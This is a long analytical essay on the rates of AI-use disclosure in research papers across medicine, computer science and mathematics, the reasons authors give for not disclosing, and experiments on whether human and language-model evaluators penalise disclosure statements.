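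Several differences could account for this twentyfold gap. The audit covered more than a year and a half of articles published before the journal began asking about AI. Papers with a disclosure were less likely to be published. Wolfrath and colleagues also counted only disclosures that named a language model and described help with the text, so they would have missed one like their own, which reports that GPT-4o helped with code and figures. An audit of published papers can therefore greatly understate how often authors disclosed AI use to the editor.

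Wolfrath and colleagues also ran Originality.ai on the articles. It flagged 195, of which six, or 3.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. In the months before chatbots became popular, the detector flagged between 0 and 2.2% of articles, presumably most of them by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about 70 of the 195 flags were false and the compliance rate would be nearer 5%, which is still very low. Some authors may also have told the editor about their AI use without the statement appearing in print.

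Disclosure was slightly more common in medical education journals. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles (2.5%) from January to July 2025. Nearly half were in one journal, *BMC Medical Education*, and nine journals had none. Authors don't always put a statement where an auditor would look for it. One editor interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* asks authors to disclose in the methods section or another logical place, but had yet to see a statement in the methods.

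### Computer science conferences

Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi compared what the field's rules require, what researchers want to read and what authors write. Of 65 leading conferences, 35 had disclosure rules. Of these, 29 borrowed closely from a computing society's policy, and 21 linked to, mentioned or quoted ACM's. The societies had revised their policies between one and four times since early 2023, and only in minor ways, although the tools had changed enormously.

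They then used a language model to find and classify the AI-use statements in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. On a sample of 100 papers, the model extracted the same statements as human annotators but was somewhat less reliable at classifying the tasks. At ICLR, 64% of papers had a statement. At EMNLP, where authors could disclose in the paper or on a checklist, 40% did.

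The ICLR figure gives a minimum compliance rate. The 2026 rule covered any use of a language model, and 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing, so hardly any of them can have merely denied using AI. At least 62% of the authors who used AI therefore disclosed something (64% × 96.5%). Because that is a share of all submissions, the compliance rate is higher if some papers involved no AI. The calculation doesn't measure whether authors disclosed everything.

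They mostly disclosed the uses that readers care least about. The 109 computer scientists in the survey rated disclosure as least necessary for tasks such as editing for readability, and most necessary for generating synthetic data.

| Task | ICLR 2026 statements that mention it | EMNLP 2025 statements that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the paper | 96.5% | 81.4% |
| Creating or editing code | 16.1% | 23.3% |
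| Generating synthetic data | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating the paper | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Some of the low figures may have an innocent explanation. Nearly every paper needs editing but few need synthetic data, so a low share of statements mentioning synthetic data doesn't prove that anyone hid it. The figure for code is harder to explain this way, because machine learning researchers write a lot of code, and by autumn 2025 many programmers used AI for it every day. Five statements in six don't mention using AI for code. Either those researchers wrote their code without it, or many of them thought it wasn't worth mentioning or preferred not to say.

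The statements also lacked much of what readers wanted. In the survey, 71% of respondents expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements. Almost half of the ICLR statements listed what the authors had *not* used AI for, which respondents considered the least necessary detail. Fewer than half of respondents wanted the name of the model, although many journals ask for it.

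Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a fill-in template that covers the expected details. It would remind authors to say how they checked the AI's work, but it could also make copied statements more common. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement in 95 unrelated papers, and Pangram flagged it as AI-generated. Authors may have asked a chatbot for a disclosure and received the same text, or copied it from one another.

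After the section became mandatory for ICLR 2027, none of the 160 papers that Leysen and colleagues sampled reported using no AI, so such papers are unlikely to make up more than about 2% of the conference. Reports of more substantial use also increased. In 61% of the sample, authors disclosed more than help with writing and similar tasks, whereas a year earlier only one statement in six had mentioned code. AI agents improved a great deal in that year, so some of the increase must reflect real changes in how people work. But the new rule also named specific tasks, such as "interpret results", which made it harder for authors to mention only help with grammar.

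Mathematics may have changed even faster. In July 2026, *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), an essay on the website of the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, described a field in which everyone uses AI and almost nobody admits it. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The essay was one person's impression of colleagues, so the two sources can't establish a change over time. Still, half is a high rate for a field where earlier estimates found signs of AI text in only a small share of papers.

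### Form, field or date

| Papers counted | Period | Share that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Published in leading journals, all subjects | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |
| Published in JAMA Network Open | 2022 to early 2025 | 0.2% |
| Published in medical education journals | January to July 2025 | 2.5% |
| Submitted to the JAMA Network | August 2023 to October 2025 | 3.3% |
| Submitted to BMJ journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
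| Accepted at EMNLP | 2025 | 40% |
| New mathematics papers | November 2026 | about 50% |
| Submitted to ICLR 2026 | autumn 2025 | 64% |
| Submitted to ICLR 2027 | autumn 2026 | 100% of a sample of 160 |

Disclosure has become more common almost everywhere, so some of the differences between rates in the table come from when they were measured. At BMJ journals, for example, the rate rose from 4.5% in April 2024 to 7.3% that October. Timing can't explain the largest gap, though, because both rates are from autumn 2025, when about 6% of authors disclosed AI use to the JAMA Network and 64% disclosed it to ICLR.

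A compulsory question alone doesn't explain it either, because both medical publishers asked one. Authors can answer "no" to such a question in a second. ICLR's authors had to write something in the paper itself, where coauthors, reviewers and eventually the public would read it, and the conference threatened to reject papers over undisclosed use. It's unclear how much each of these contributed, because no venue has yet tested one form against another on randomly chosen authors.

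The field probably matters at least as much. Computer scientists use AI more than most researchers and have less reason to be embarrassed about it, since many of them build it. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite survey evidence that researchers in quantitative and experimental fields are more open to using and disclosing AI. Machine learning researchers also see dozens of AI-use statements in the papers they read and can conclude that such statements are normal, while a surgeon who reads JAMA Network Open would almost never have seen one.

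ICLR's two years come closest to testing the form's effect, since the field stayed the same. The disclosure rate rose from 64% to nearly 100% when the section became mandatory, but most of the gap in disclosure rates between medicine and machine learning already existed before that change.

Medical journals will soon provide a better test of how much the form affects disclosure. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) announced in November, in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require an explicit AI-use statement in every published paper. They add that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. If most papers in these journals report AI use, the low rates at BMJ and JAMA were mainly due to the form. If most report none, the field's habits affect disclosure more than its forms do.

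### What researchers say about their silence

Some people who don't disclose their AI use readily admit this in other settings. Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers, writes on The Scholarly Kitchen that they often confess to using AI for far more of their work than they like to admit. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 5,000 researchers, those who had used AI on a manuscript often said they hadn't disclosed it, according to Library Learning Space (2025).

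The same survey suggests that people are reluctant to admit using AI, even in a questionnaire. According to the World Economic Forum, 90% of respondents were comfortable with AI for editing or translation and 65% supported AI-assisted writing, but only 8% said they had used it to write a paper. Many respondents may have approved of uses they had never tried, and having AI write a paper goes further than having it edit one, but 8% still looks low next to the 23% of AACR abstracts with detected AI text the year before.

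In *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026) report on a survey of 1,017 researchers for the publisher Springer Nature. A third said they had never disclosed AI use when submitting or publishing, and 39% said they always did. Senior academics were more likely to say "always" (47%). In medicine, 70% said they always disclosed and 9% said they never did, while in science and engineering 34% said "always".

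The answers from medicine are very hard to square with the journals' own counts. In the survey as a whole, 69% of respondents used AI at least occasionally. If that held in medicine, and 70% of those users always disclosed it, nearly half of medical papers could carry a statement. The JAMA Network's highest rate was 6%. Some of the difference is legitimate, since occasional users don't use AI on every paper. But many respondents must have overstated their candour or had a narrow idea of what counts as AI use. (Springer Nature ran the survey with a communications firm and presents it alongside a new journal for AI-assisted research. Its post also doesn't make clear whether the third who never disclosed includes people who had nothing to disclose.)

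Surveys and essays give three main reasons for silence. Stigma gets the most attention. Times Higher Education put it in the headline of its report on He and Bu, but He and Bu had not asked authors about their motives and suggest stigma only as one possible explanation, along with unclear rules. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) describes why an author might see a risk in both using AI and avoiding it. Journals don't explain how they will treat a disclosure, so a well-written paper that admits to AI help might score lower. Yet an author who submits important data in awkward English might be asked why they didn't use AI.

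Mathematicians worry less about errors than about credit, because anyone competent can check a proof, whoever or whatever produced it. The essay from Washington University in St. Louis argues that authors fear readers will take "AI helped with a calculation" to mean that AI had the ideas. A blanket "we used AI" invites this mistake, so the essay recommends a plain acknowledgment for help with typesetting, literature or calculations, and a separate, more careful sentence if AI shaped the proof.

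The second reason is that authors don't know what they have to disclose. This uncertainty was also widespread in *Nature*'s survey, according to Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing*. Perlis and colleagues' reply to a reader's letter, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, also suggests that authors may differ over which uses need disclosing. Matsubara notes that many journals want disclosure when AI has helped to "edit" a text but not when it has checked the grammar, and authors have to decide for themselves where one ends and the other begins. A reader who commented on the Times Higher Education report had used voice recognition for years because of a disability. The reader wrote that it is a form of AI but that they would resent having it placed in the same category as ChatGPT.

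Bradford reports that Glynn, the data scientist who calls nondisclosure a lie, wants publishers to deal with this by dropping vague exemptions such as the one for "light editing". That would remove one excuse, but the person with voice recognition software would then have to decide whether dictation counts as AI use.

The third reason is that AI has come to seem like an ordinary tool, similar to a spellchecker, which nobody reports using. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi's summary of a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues (2025), people may not disclose AI use because they have decided for themselves that it was appropriate, or because it has become normal. The Washington University essay compares AI to the algebra software that mathematicians use to check calculations, which they mention only if the calculation is itself the contribution. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to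 Disclose AI Use?* adds, from earlier research, that it matters whether the writer asked for help or the software offered it. Someone who accepts a suggestion in a word processor may not feel that they have "used AI".

The ICLR 2026 and BMJ statements mention editing often and research uses rarely. If researchers kept quiet only because AI seemed ordinary, nearly the opposite would be true: they would leave out editing and mention unusual uses, such as generating data or proposing a hypothesis. Confusion about thresholds doesn't explain the pattern well either, because the rules are most confusing about editing. The pattern fits better with authors disclosing what is harmless and keeping quiet about what might count against them. But perhaps they just used AI mainly for editing, as most people probably did in 2024. The ICLR 2027 statements mention far more code and research work, which suggests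 that authors will report such uses if the form includes a question about them and everyone else has to answer it too.

Each reason calls for a different remedy, and *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) presents a form designed to combine several. The form prompts authors to recall how they used AI at each stage, from the first idea to administrative work, and then generates the disclosure statement. It leaves out basic proofreading, which settles one question about how much AI use requires disclosure, and its neutral wording is meant to reduce shame. Coauthors can fill it in together and reuse it for another journal. This should help people who forgot or were unsure, but someone who has decided to hide their AI use can give false answers on this form as easily as on any other.

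Authors who disclose AI use before others do put themselves at a disadvantage that no form can remove. According to the Washington University essay, disclosure would do authors almost no harm if everyone did it, but each author does better by waiting for others to start. Nearly everyone in a field can then end up using AI and staying silent until a scandal forces the field to deal with it. A mandatory section avoids this problem by making all authors start at once. But an author who expects reviewers to mark down papers for using AI in the research still has a reason to describe that use as help with editing.

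## Experiments with human evaluators

Authors who don't disclose their AI use often fear that evaluators would mark them down for it. Researchers test this by giving people identical work and varying only what they learn about AI. For example, one group might read a cover letter with a statement that the applicant used ChatGPT, while another reads the same letter without it. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, a reliable gap between the groups' average ratings measures the disclosure penalty. Journals' own records can't be used to measure it, because papers that disclose AI use may simply be weaker.

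The experiments use different scales, so researchers often express the gap as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of ratings). If disclosure lowers ratings by d = 0.24, a random rating from the group without disclosure will be higher than a random rating from the group with it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure had no effect.

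The result also depends on what the comparison group sees, which may be no mention of AI, a statement that the author used none, or a label that credits the work to a human. The comparison with no mention of AI matters most for an author who used AI and has to decide whether to disclose it.

### Trust in people who disclose

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants consistently placed less trust in people and firms that disclosed AI use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) says more than 5,000 people took part and gives three of the results: students trusted a professor 16% less if the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20% less.

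Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to lower legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in a proper and accepted way. People assume that a professor reads the essays, and they learn from the disclosure that this one had AI do some of the reading. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, also attributes the loss to breaking the expectation that humans do such work.

Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked the output, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Authors therefore can't assume that disclosing language polishing is harmless. But authors at ICLR 2027 are in a different position from people who disclose in an experiment, because practically every paper there reports AI use and reviewers can hardly distrust everyone.

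Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use, for instance with a detector. Whether this favors disclosure depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, staying silent loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is below 50%, and it is far below that at every journal.

Lower trust from an evaluator also doesn't necessarily lead to an unfavorable decision. A reviewer who trusts an author less might check the proofs more carefully, find nothing wrong and accept the paper.

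### Competence and effort

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with more than 4,000 people, on how others see employees who use AI. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif became interested after employees at several organisations said they hesitated to use AI because of the social dynamics rather than poor output. Participants in the first experiment shared this worry, expecting others to see them as lazier, less diligent and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source.

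The second experiment showed that they had reason to worry. Participants rated employees who used AI worse on all three traits than employees who had other help or none, so the penalty is not just for needing help. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, adds that AI users fared worse than people who asked a colleague or used other software.

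The team also set up a hiring task in which participants had a financial reason to choose well. Those who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate, as the researchers' poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024) reports. Participants who used AI often didn't hold it against candidates. In the last experiment, perceived laziness accounted for the penalty, which vanished when AI was clearly useful for the task. An applicant who has to disclose may therefore do well to explain why AI made sense for the job. (Participants in these experiments judged people known to use AI, though, and a disclosure rule usually asks about one piece of work.)

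*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same piece of Python code, supposedly written by another engineer either with or without AI. Ratings of the code didn't change when AI was said to have been used, but ratings of the author's competence fell. The average competence rating was 6.80 out of 11 without AI and 6.18 with it, a drop of 9%, according to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025).

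The drop was 0.83 points when the engineers believed a woman had written the code and 0.41 when they believed a man had. It also depended on whether the engineers had adopted AI themselves. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), which reports a similar later experiment, puts the overall penalty in this earlier one at d = 0.31. The penalty was 0.46 among engineers who had not adopted AI and almost zero (0.02) among those who had.

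A lower competence rating may be reasonable, because code written with AI help is weaker evidence of what its author can do alone. Employers ask about AI in hiring tests for the same reason. But that reasoning applies equally to men and women, so it can't justify a penalty twice as large for women. If the result holds elsewhere, an employer who requires every applicant to disclose AI use would harm women more, even though the rule is the same for everyone.

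Women at the company also used the AI tool less. Among engineers who had adopted it, women sent a median of 222 prompts and men 327. This would fit with a fear of harsher judgement, but the difference was tiny compared with the variation between individuals and could have many other causes.

### Stories, music and news

The largest set of experiments is about creative writing. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans had 27,491 people evaluate writing samples in 16 experiments. ChatGPT had produced the samples, but participants differed in whether they believed a human, an AI model or both had written them. Ratings were 6.2% lower on average (d = 0.24) when participants believed AI was involved, even if only as a helper. They saw such writing as less authentic, which explained at least part of the drop.

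The researchers tried to remove the penalty by changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and describing the writing as a collaboration, but nothing reliably worked, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Their failure makes the penalty more convincing, even though the *Online Appendix* calls the approach exploratory, with the focus of each study depending on earlier results. Such freedom often weakens findings because researchers can keep searching until they find an effect, but these researchers were searching for ways to remove one.

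But the researchers collected their data between March 2023 and June 2024, when many readers were still new to AI writing, and they leave open whether the penalty will last. If it has lasted, a 6% drop in a finalist's ratings could decide a close vote for a literary prize such as the Nebula Awards, whose short-lived disclosure rule would have told voters how finalists had used AI.

*Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard a short piece of game music. Some believed that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others believed that a first-year music student had. Both composers' reputations suffered when participants learned that the composer had collaborated with AI, although participants assumed that Zimmer had relied on it less.

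Carnevale's team then had people judge an advertising employee with a reputation for creativity. In different versions, the employee used AI for creative work, used it only for administrative tasks, avoided it on principle, or said nothing about it. Disclosing AI use hurt the employee's reputation, while saying "I don't use AI" brought no advantage over silence. This is another reason to doubt that people who don't use AI will say so and thereby expose those who do, since they have little reason to speak up if evaluators don't reward them for it.

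The penalty for a news article was much smaller. In *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Cheong, Guo and colleagues showed 1,970 people the same human-written health article. Some also saw a note saying that the author had created it "with assistance from Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools". Participants rated the article's trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing, and how likely they were to share it. The note lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. About a fifth of participants couldn't correctly recall whether they had seen a note, so the effect on attentive readers may have been larger, but probably still below 0.2 points.

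Cheong and colleagues also varied the author's photo, name and biography, and found no significant difference in the human raters' penalty by the author's race or gender. The engineers' results may differ because of what people were rating. Cheong's raters judged an article, whereas the engineers' extra penalty for women was in their ratings of competence. Their ratings of the code didn't change.

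In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins had 547 participants read a work email or social media post in favour of remote work, then told them whether the sender had written it alone, written it with AI help or left it entirely to AI. Participants rated the messages that involved AI as less trustworthy, authentic and useful. They also thought it was important to disclose AI use, even though they would penalise senders who did.

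### Experiments that found no penalty

The clearest contrary result comes from Butler and colleagues' experiment at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Each of 447 software engineers reviewed four pieces of code by fictional colleagues. Two came with a sentence saying that AI had assisted with the code, and two with a sentence saying it hadn't. The researchers shuffled these labels, so the same code had an AI label for some engineers but not for others. They also presented half of the fictional colleagues as junior and half as senior.

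The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or the author's competence. The estimated competence penalty was d = 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a penalty as large as the 0.31 from the earlier experiment with engineers. The "junior" label lowered competence ratings by about 0.18 standard deviations, so a label could lower these engineers' ratings even when the code was identical.

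Butler and colleagues think the AI label made no difference because nearly all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, which found no penalty among adopters. But some engineers may have overlooked the label, which was one sentence in the note accompanying the code, and the researchers didn't ask whether they had seen it. In the optional written feedback, 28 of 238 comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest, so at least some engineers noticed the label, though how many is unknown.

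The engineers may also have guessed what the study was about, since each saw code with and without AI. Cheong and colleagues dropped a similar design after a pilot because participants quickly realised that the researchers were testing them for bias. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and the engineers had to email their results to a study coordinator at the company, so some might have been reluctant to look prejudiced against AI, although they did mark down junior colleagues.

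*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found that disclosure might even help. The study recruited 69 people with machine learning expertise to read abstracts of papers from before ChatGPT. Each abstract had three versions: the original, one edited by a language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. About half of the readers knew which version they were reading, while the others had to guess. The average trust ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, were as follows.

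| Version of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

When readers then saw all three versions and chose a favourite, 55% of those who knew each version's origin picked the AI-edited one. Those who had to guess showed no clear preference.

Akpinar and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about a text's origin leads readers to search for signs of AI. Readers who didn't know the origin looked for odd phrases and other clues, while informed readers paid more attention to evidence and results. The uninformed readers were poor at detecting AI, suspecting its involvement in 18 of 32 human-written abstracts but in only 13 of 33 that AI had written entirely. One reader praised an AI-written abstract as the work of a well-educated researcher.

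This doesn't show that a journal author would benefit from disclosing. The researchers tested whether each average differed from zero but didn't directly test the gap between informed and uninformed readers, which could be partly due to chance with only 69 people. They also repeatedly asked the uninformed readers to guess whether AI was involved, which must have made them more suspicious than a reviewer who sees no AI-use statement and doesn't suspect AI use. The informed readers got reliable information from the researchers, while a reviewer has only the author's word.

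*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that most resembles peer review, but it did not test disclosure to reviewers. In it, 297 people with a computer science background edited abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some received the original abstract of a published paper and others a version by GPT-4o, and only some knew which kind they had. They could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted their edited version. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, accepted abstracts that began as AI text about as often as the others.

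None of the reviewers knew where an abstract came from, so the experiment suggests that a lightly edited AI abstract can be about as good as a human one, but it did not test how reviewers would react to a disclosure statement. Telling the editors did help, because those who knew they were working on AI text tended to make careful stylistic changes, which improved the abstract's chances of acceptance.

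### Reviews of real papers

Real reviews have genuine stakes, which experiments lack, but the papers differ in more than their use of AI. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. They estimated AI use from word frequencies, much as He and Bu did for journals, and counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if more than 15% of its text seemed to come from a language model. By this measure, only about 3% of papers at the latest ICLR they studied were AI-assisted.

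At ICLR 2024 and 2025, reviewers who had not used AI gave an average rating of 5.12 to papers without detected AI text and 4.15 to papers with it. Much of that gap probably arose because AI-assisted papers were more common among the weaker submissions, rather than from the reviewers' attitude to AI. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary of the further analysis, human reviewers rated weak papers lower if they contained detected AI text, but didn't do the same to strong papers.

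Reviewers may forgive AI text when the science is good and treat it as a further sign of carelessness when it isn't. Or they may not have noticed the AI text at all. Weak papers could be more likely to contain vague AI paragraphs, which would deserve a lower rating whoever wrote them. Few of the reviewers can have been reacting to an AI-use statement, because these papers went through review before ICLR announced its disclosure rule.

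### Why the results differ

The table covers the experiments that varied what evaluators knew about AI use and that give the size or direction of the effect on their judgments of the work or its author.

| Experiment | Evaluators | What they judged | Effect of learning about AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann | Over 5,000 people | Trust in various professionals and firms | Down 16–20% in three of the experiments |
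| Reif and colleagues | Over 4,000 people | Employees and job candidates | Lazier, less competent |
| Raj and colleagues | 27,491 people | Creative writing | Down 6.2% (d = 0.24) |
| Cheong and colleagues | 1,970 people | News article | Down by less than 0.15 of 7 points |
| Acar and colleagues | 1,026 engineers | Author of code | Competence down 9% (d = 0.31) |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | Code and its author | None detected |
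| Akpinar and colleagues | 69 machine learning experts | Abstracts | Higher ratings than among readers left guessing |

The evaluators' own experience with AI explains much of this. The penalty was absent among engineers who had adopted AI, among those at Microsoft, and among Reif and colleagues' participants who often used AI. All of Akpinar and colleagues' readers had also used language models. Schilke and Reimann partly disagree. They found a smaller penalty among people with favourable views of technology, but it didn't disappear, and Reimann told Ober that even frequent AI users lost trust. Nobody assigned evaluators at random to use AI, so something else about early adopters could make them more tolerant, but experience with AI is still the best-supported explanation.

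If this explanation is right, the penalty should be small at a machine learning conference and larger in a field where many reviewers avoid AI. It should also shrink over time. Today's penalty would then be smaller than the one in the older data on creative writing, though 2026 papers by Carnevale and by Sahebi and colleagues suggest that it persists among the general public.

The effect of disclosure also depends on whether people are judging the work or its author. The engineers in Acar and colleagues' study thought less of the author but not of the code. Akpinar and colleagues cite a similar result by Rae, whose participants trusted a text equally with or without an AI label but saw its creator as less qualified and less hard-working when the label was present. These results are reassuring for journals, which mainly judge the work, but worrying for job applicants, who are judged as people.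 Creative writing is an exception because readers value a story partly as something a person wanted to say, so learning that AI helped can change their opinion of the story itself.

A smaller role for AI usually brings a smaller penalty. Leysen and colleagues summarise research in which readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and in which the harm from an "AI-generated" label on news came mostly from readers taking it to mean that no human was involved. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, informed readers trusted the AI-edited abstracts most and the AI-written ones least. But in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, even people who said they had used AI only for proofreading were trusted less.

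According to Butler and colleagues, people who disclosed AI help earned less trust than an AI system that did the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that shared work makes it unclear who was in charge. Stating who did what might reduce this doubt, but more detail can also lower trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of 40 news readers, trust fell after detailed disclosures but not after one-line ones. Readers were more likely to check the sources after either kind, which is what many disclosure rules are meant to encourage. The study is too small to settle how long a statement should be, but a journal that asks for tool, version and dates shouldn't assume that these details will make readers trust the author more.

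Suspicion is the remaining explanation. In Fourie's formula, the penalty for disclosure shrinks as readers' suspicion of AI grows, because silence no longer protects anyone. That could be why disclosure looked good in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, where the uninformed readers widely suspected AI use. It doesn't explain the result at Microsoft, where engineers compared AI-assisted code with code whose author denied using AI. Unless the engineers disbelieved the denial, they should have had no reason to suspect undisclosed AI use in either case.

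### The missing experiment

Leysen and colleagues reviewed the literature in November 2026 and found no study of whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a scientific paper. Butler and colleagues' experiment appeared the same month, but it concerns code. Reviewers are experts who spend hours on a paper, so they may care less about a label than someone who reads a story online for a few minutes, or they may use the label as a reason to reject a paper they were unsure about.

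Even a very small penalty for disclosure would matter. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of submissions. If ratings follow a bell curve and disclosure lowered a typical paper's rating by d = 0.24, as with creative writing, its chance of acceptance would fall to about 20%. In the earlier invented example, an author who stayed silent lost an average of 1 point out of 100. At ICLR's acceptance rate, an author would lose more than that by disclosing if the penalty exceeded about d = 0.03.

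None of the experiments in the table could reliably detect such a small effect. The Microsoft result is compatible with anything from a penalty of 0.13 standard deviations to a bonus of 0.06, so an author there who cared only about ratings still wouldn't know whether to disclose. The failure to detect a penalty is good news for fairness, but it doesn't establish that authors benefit from being honest.

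A large conference such as ICLR could find out by hiding each paper's AI-use section from a random half of its reviewers until they had submitted their first ratings. Conferences already run such experiments. Leysen and colleagues mention that ICML, another machine learning conference, compared rules for reviewers' use of AI in a randomised experiment in 2026. To have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.03, the organisers would need roughly 35,000 reviews. ICLR 2026 would have had enough, since it received 19,525 submissions and papers at such conferences typically get three or four reviews each.

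The organisers would also have to report results separately for each kind of AI use. In 15% of the 2027 sample, AI had done research work largely on its own, and an average over all papers could hide a heavy penalty for this group. With about 9,000 reviews of such papers, the conference could reliably detect a penalty of about 0.06, much smaller than any the experiments with code could have detected.

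## Experiments with AI evaluators

An AI model may now be the first evaluator to read an AI-use statement. In autumn 2025 AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, but the committee members who decided on the papers could read them. About 14% of the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

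Many reviewers also consult a model on their own. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed reviewers at ICML 2026. Of those barred from using AI, 22.5% admitted using it anyway. Of those allowed to use it to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the work, 36.5% admitted a forbidden use. In hiring, 35% of 1,000 American managers said their company uses AI to screen or rank applications, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*.

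### One paper, nine statements

Leysen and colleagues also ran an experiment on their sample of 160 ICLR 2027 submissions. They excluded ten papers whose AI-use section was too short to hold the longest test statement. In each of the remaining 150, they replaced only the text of that mandatory section, and six AI reviewers rated the versions from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The last two columns compare each statement with "no AI".

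| Level | What AI did, according to the statement | Average change in rating | Reviewers with a significant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | – | – |
| Writing | Checked grammar and polished the text | −0.07 to +0.13 | 0 of 6 |
| Code | Wrote experimental code, edited the text | −0.03 to +0.09 | 0 of 4 |
| Research help | Commented on the design, implemented methods, helped interpret results | −0.05 to +0.05 | 0 of 4 |
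| Agent | Planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results, drafted the paper | −0.48 to +0.03 | 3 of 6 |
| AI author | Everything, including the ideas | −4.12 to −0.22 | 6 of 6 |

Three more versions of the agent statement named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, bringing the total to nine. The statements from "writing" to "agent" closely follow real ones from the sample.

One reviewer, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The others are language models, two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and three from Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 4 Argon). Leysen and colleagues asked each language model for a rating alone and, separately, for a written review followed by a rating. Every reviewer twice rated each version it received, for a total of 23,652 reviews at about six cents each.

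A paper's quality is likely to affect its rating far more than any statement does, so the researchers compared ratings of the same paper under different statements. They subtracted each paper's average rating under "no AI" from its average under a given statement, then averaged these differences over all the papers.

They also had to guard against false alarms. The agent statement alone required 12 tests: two ways of reading Jev's answers, plus two settings for each of five language models. If the statement had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one was "significant" at the usual 5% level. Holm's correction ranks the results by strength of evidence. The strongest must have a p-value below 5% divided by 12, or about 0.4%, the next below 5% divided by 11, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 12 at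 5% or less.

Jev, Sonnet and Argon were the three reviewers that penalised the agent statement. Sonnet and Argon weren't tested on the statements about code and research help, because running these two models on every version would have cost too much. The reassuring results for those two levels therefore don't cover the two language models that penalised the agent statement most.

All five language models penalised the agent statement less when they wrote a review first. Argon's penalty, for example, fell from 0.48 to 0.32, and Flash's penalty for the AI author statement fell from 4.12 to 0.51. A model that has just listed a paper's strengths and weaknesses probably has more to base its rating on than one sentence about AI. A conference that wants AI ratings might therefore benefit from asking for the review first.

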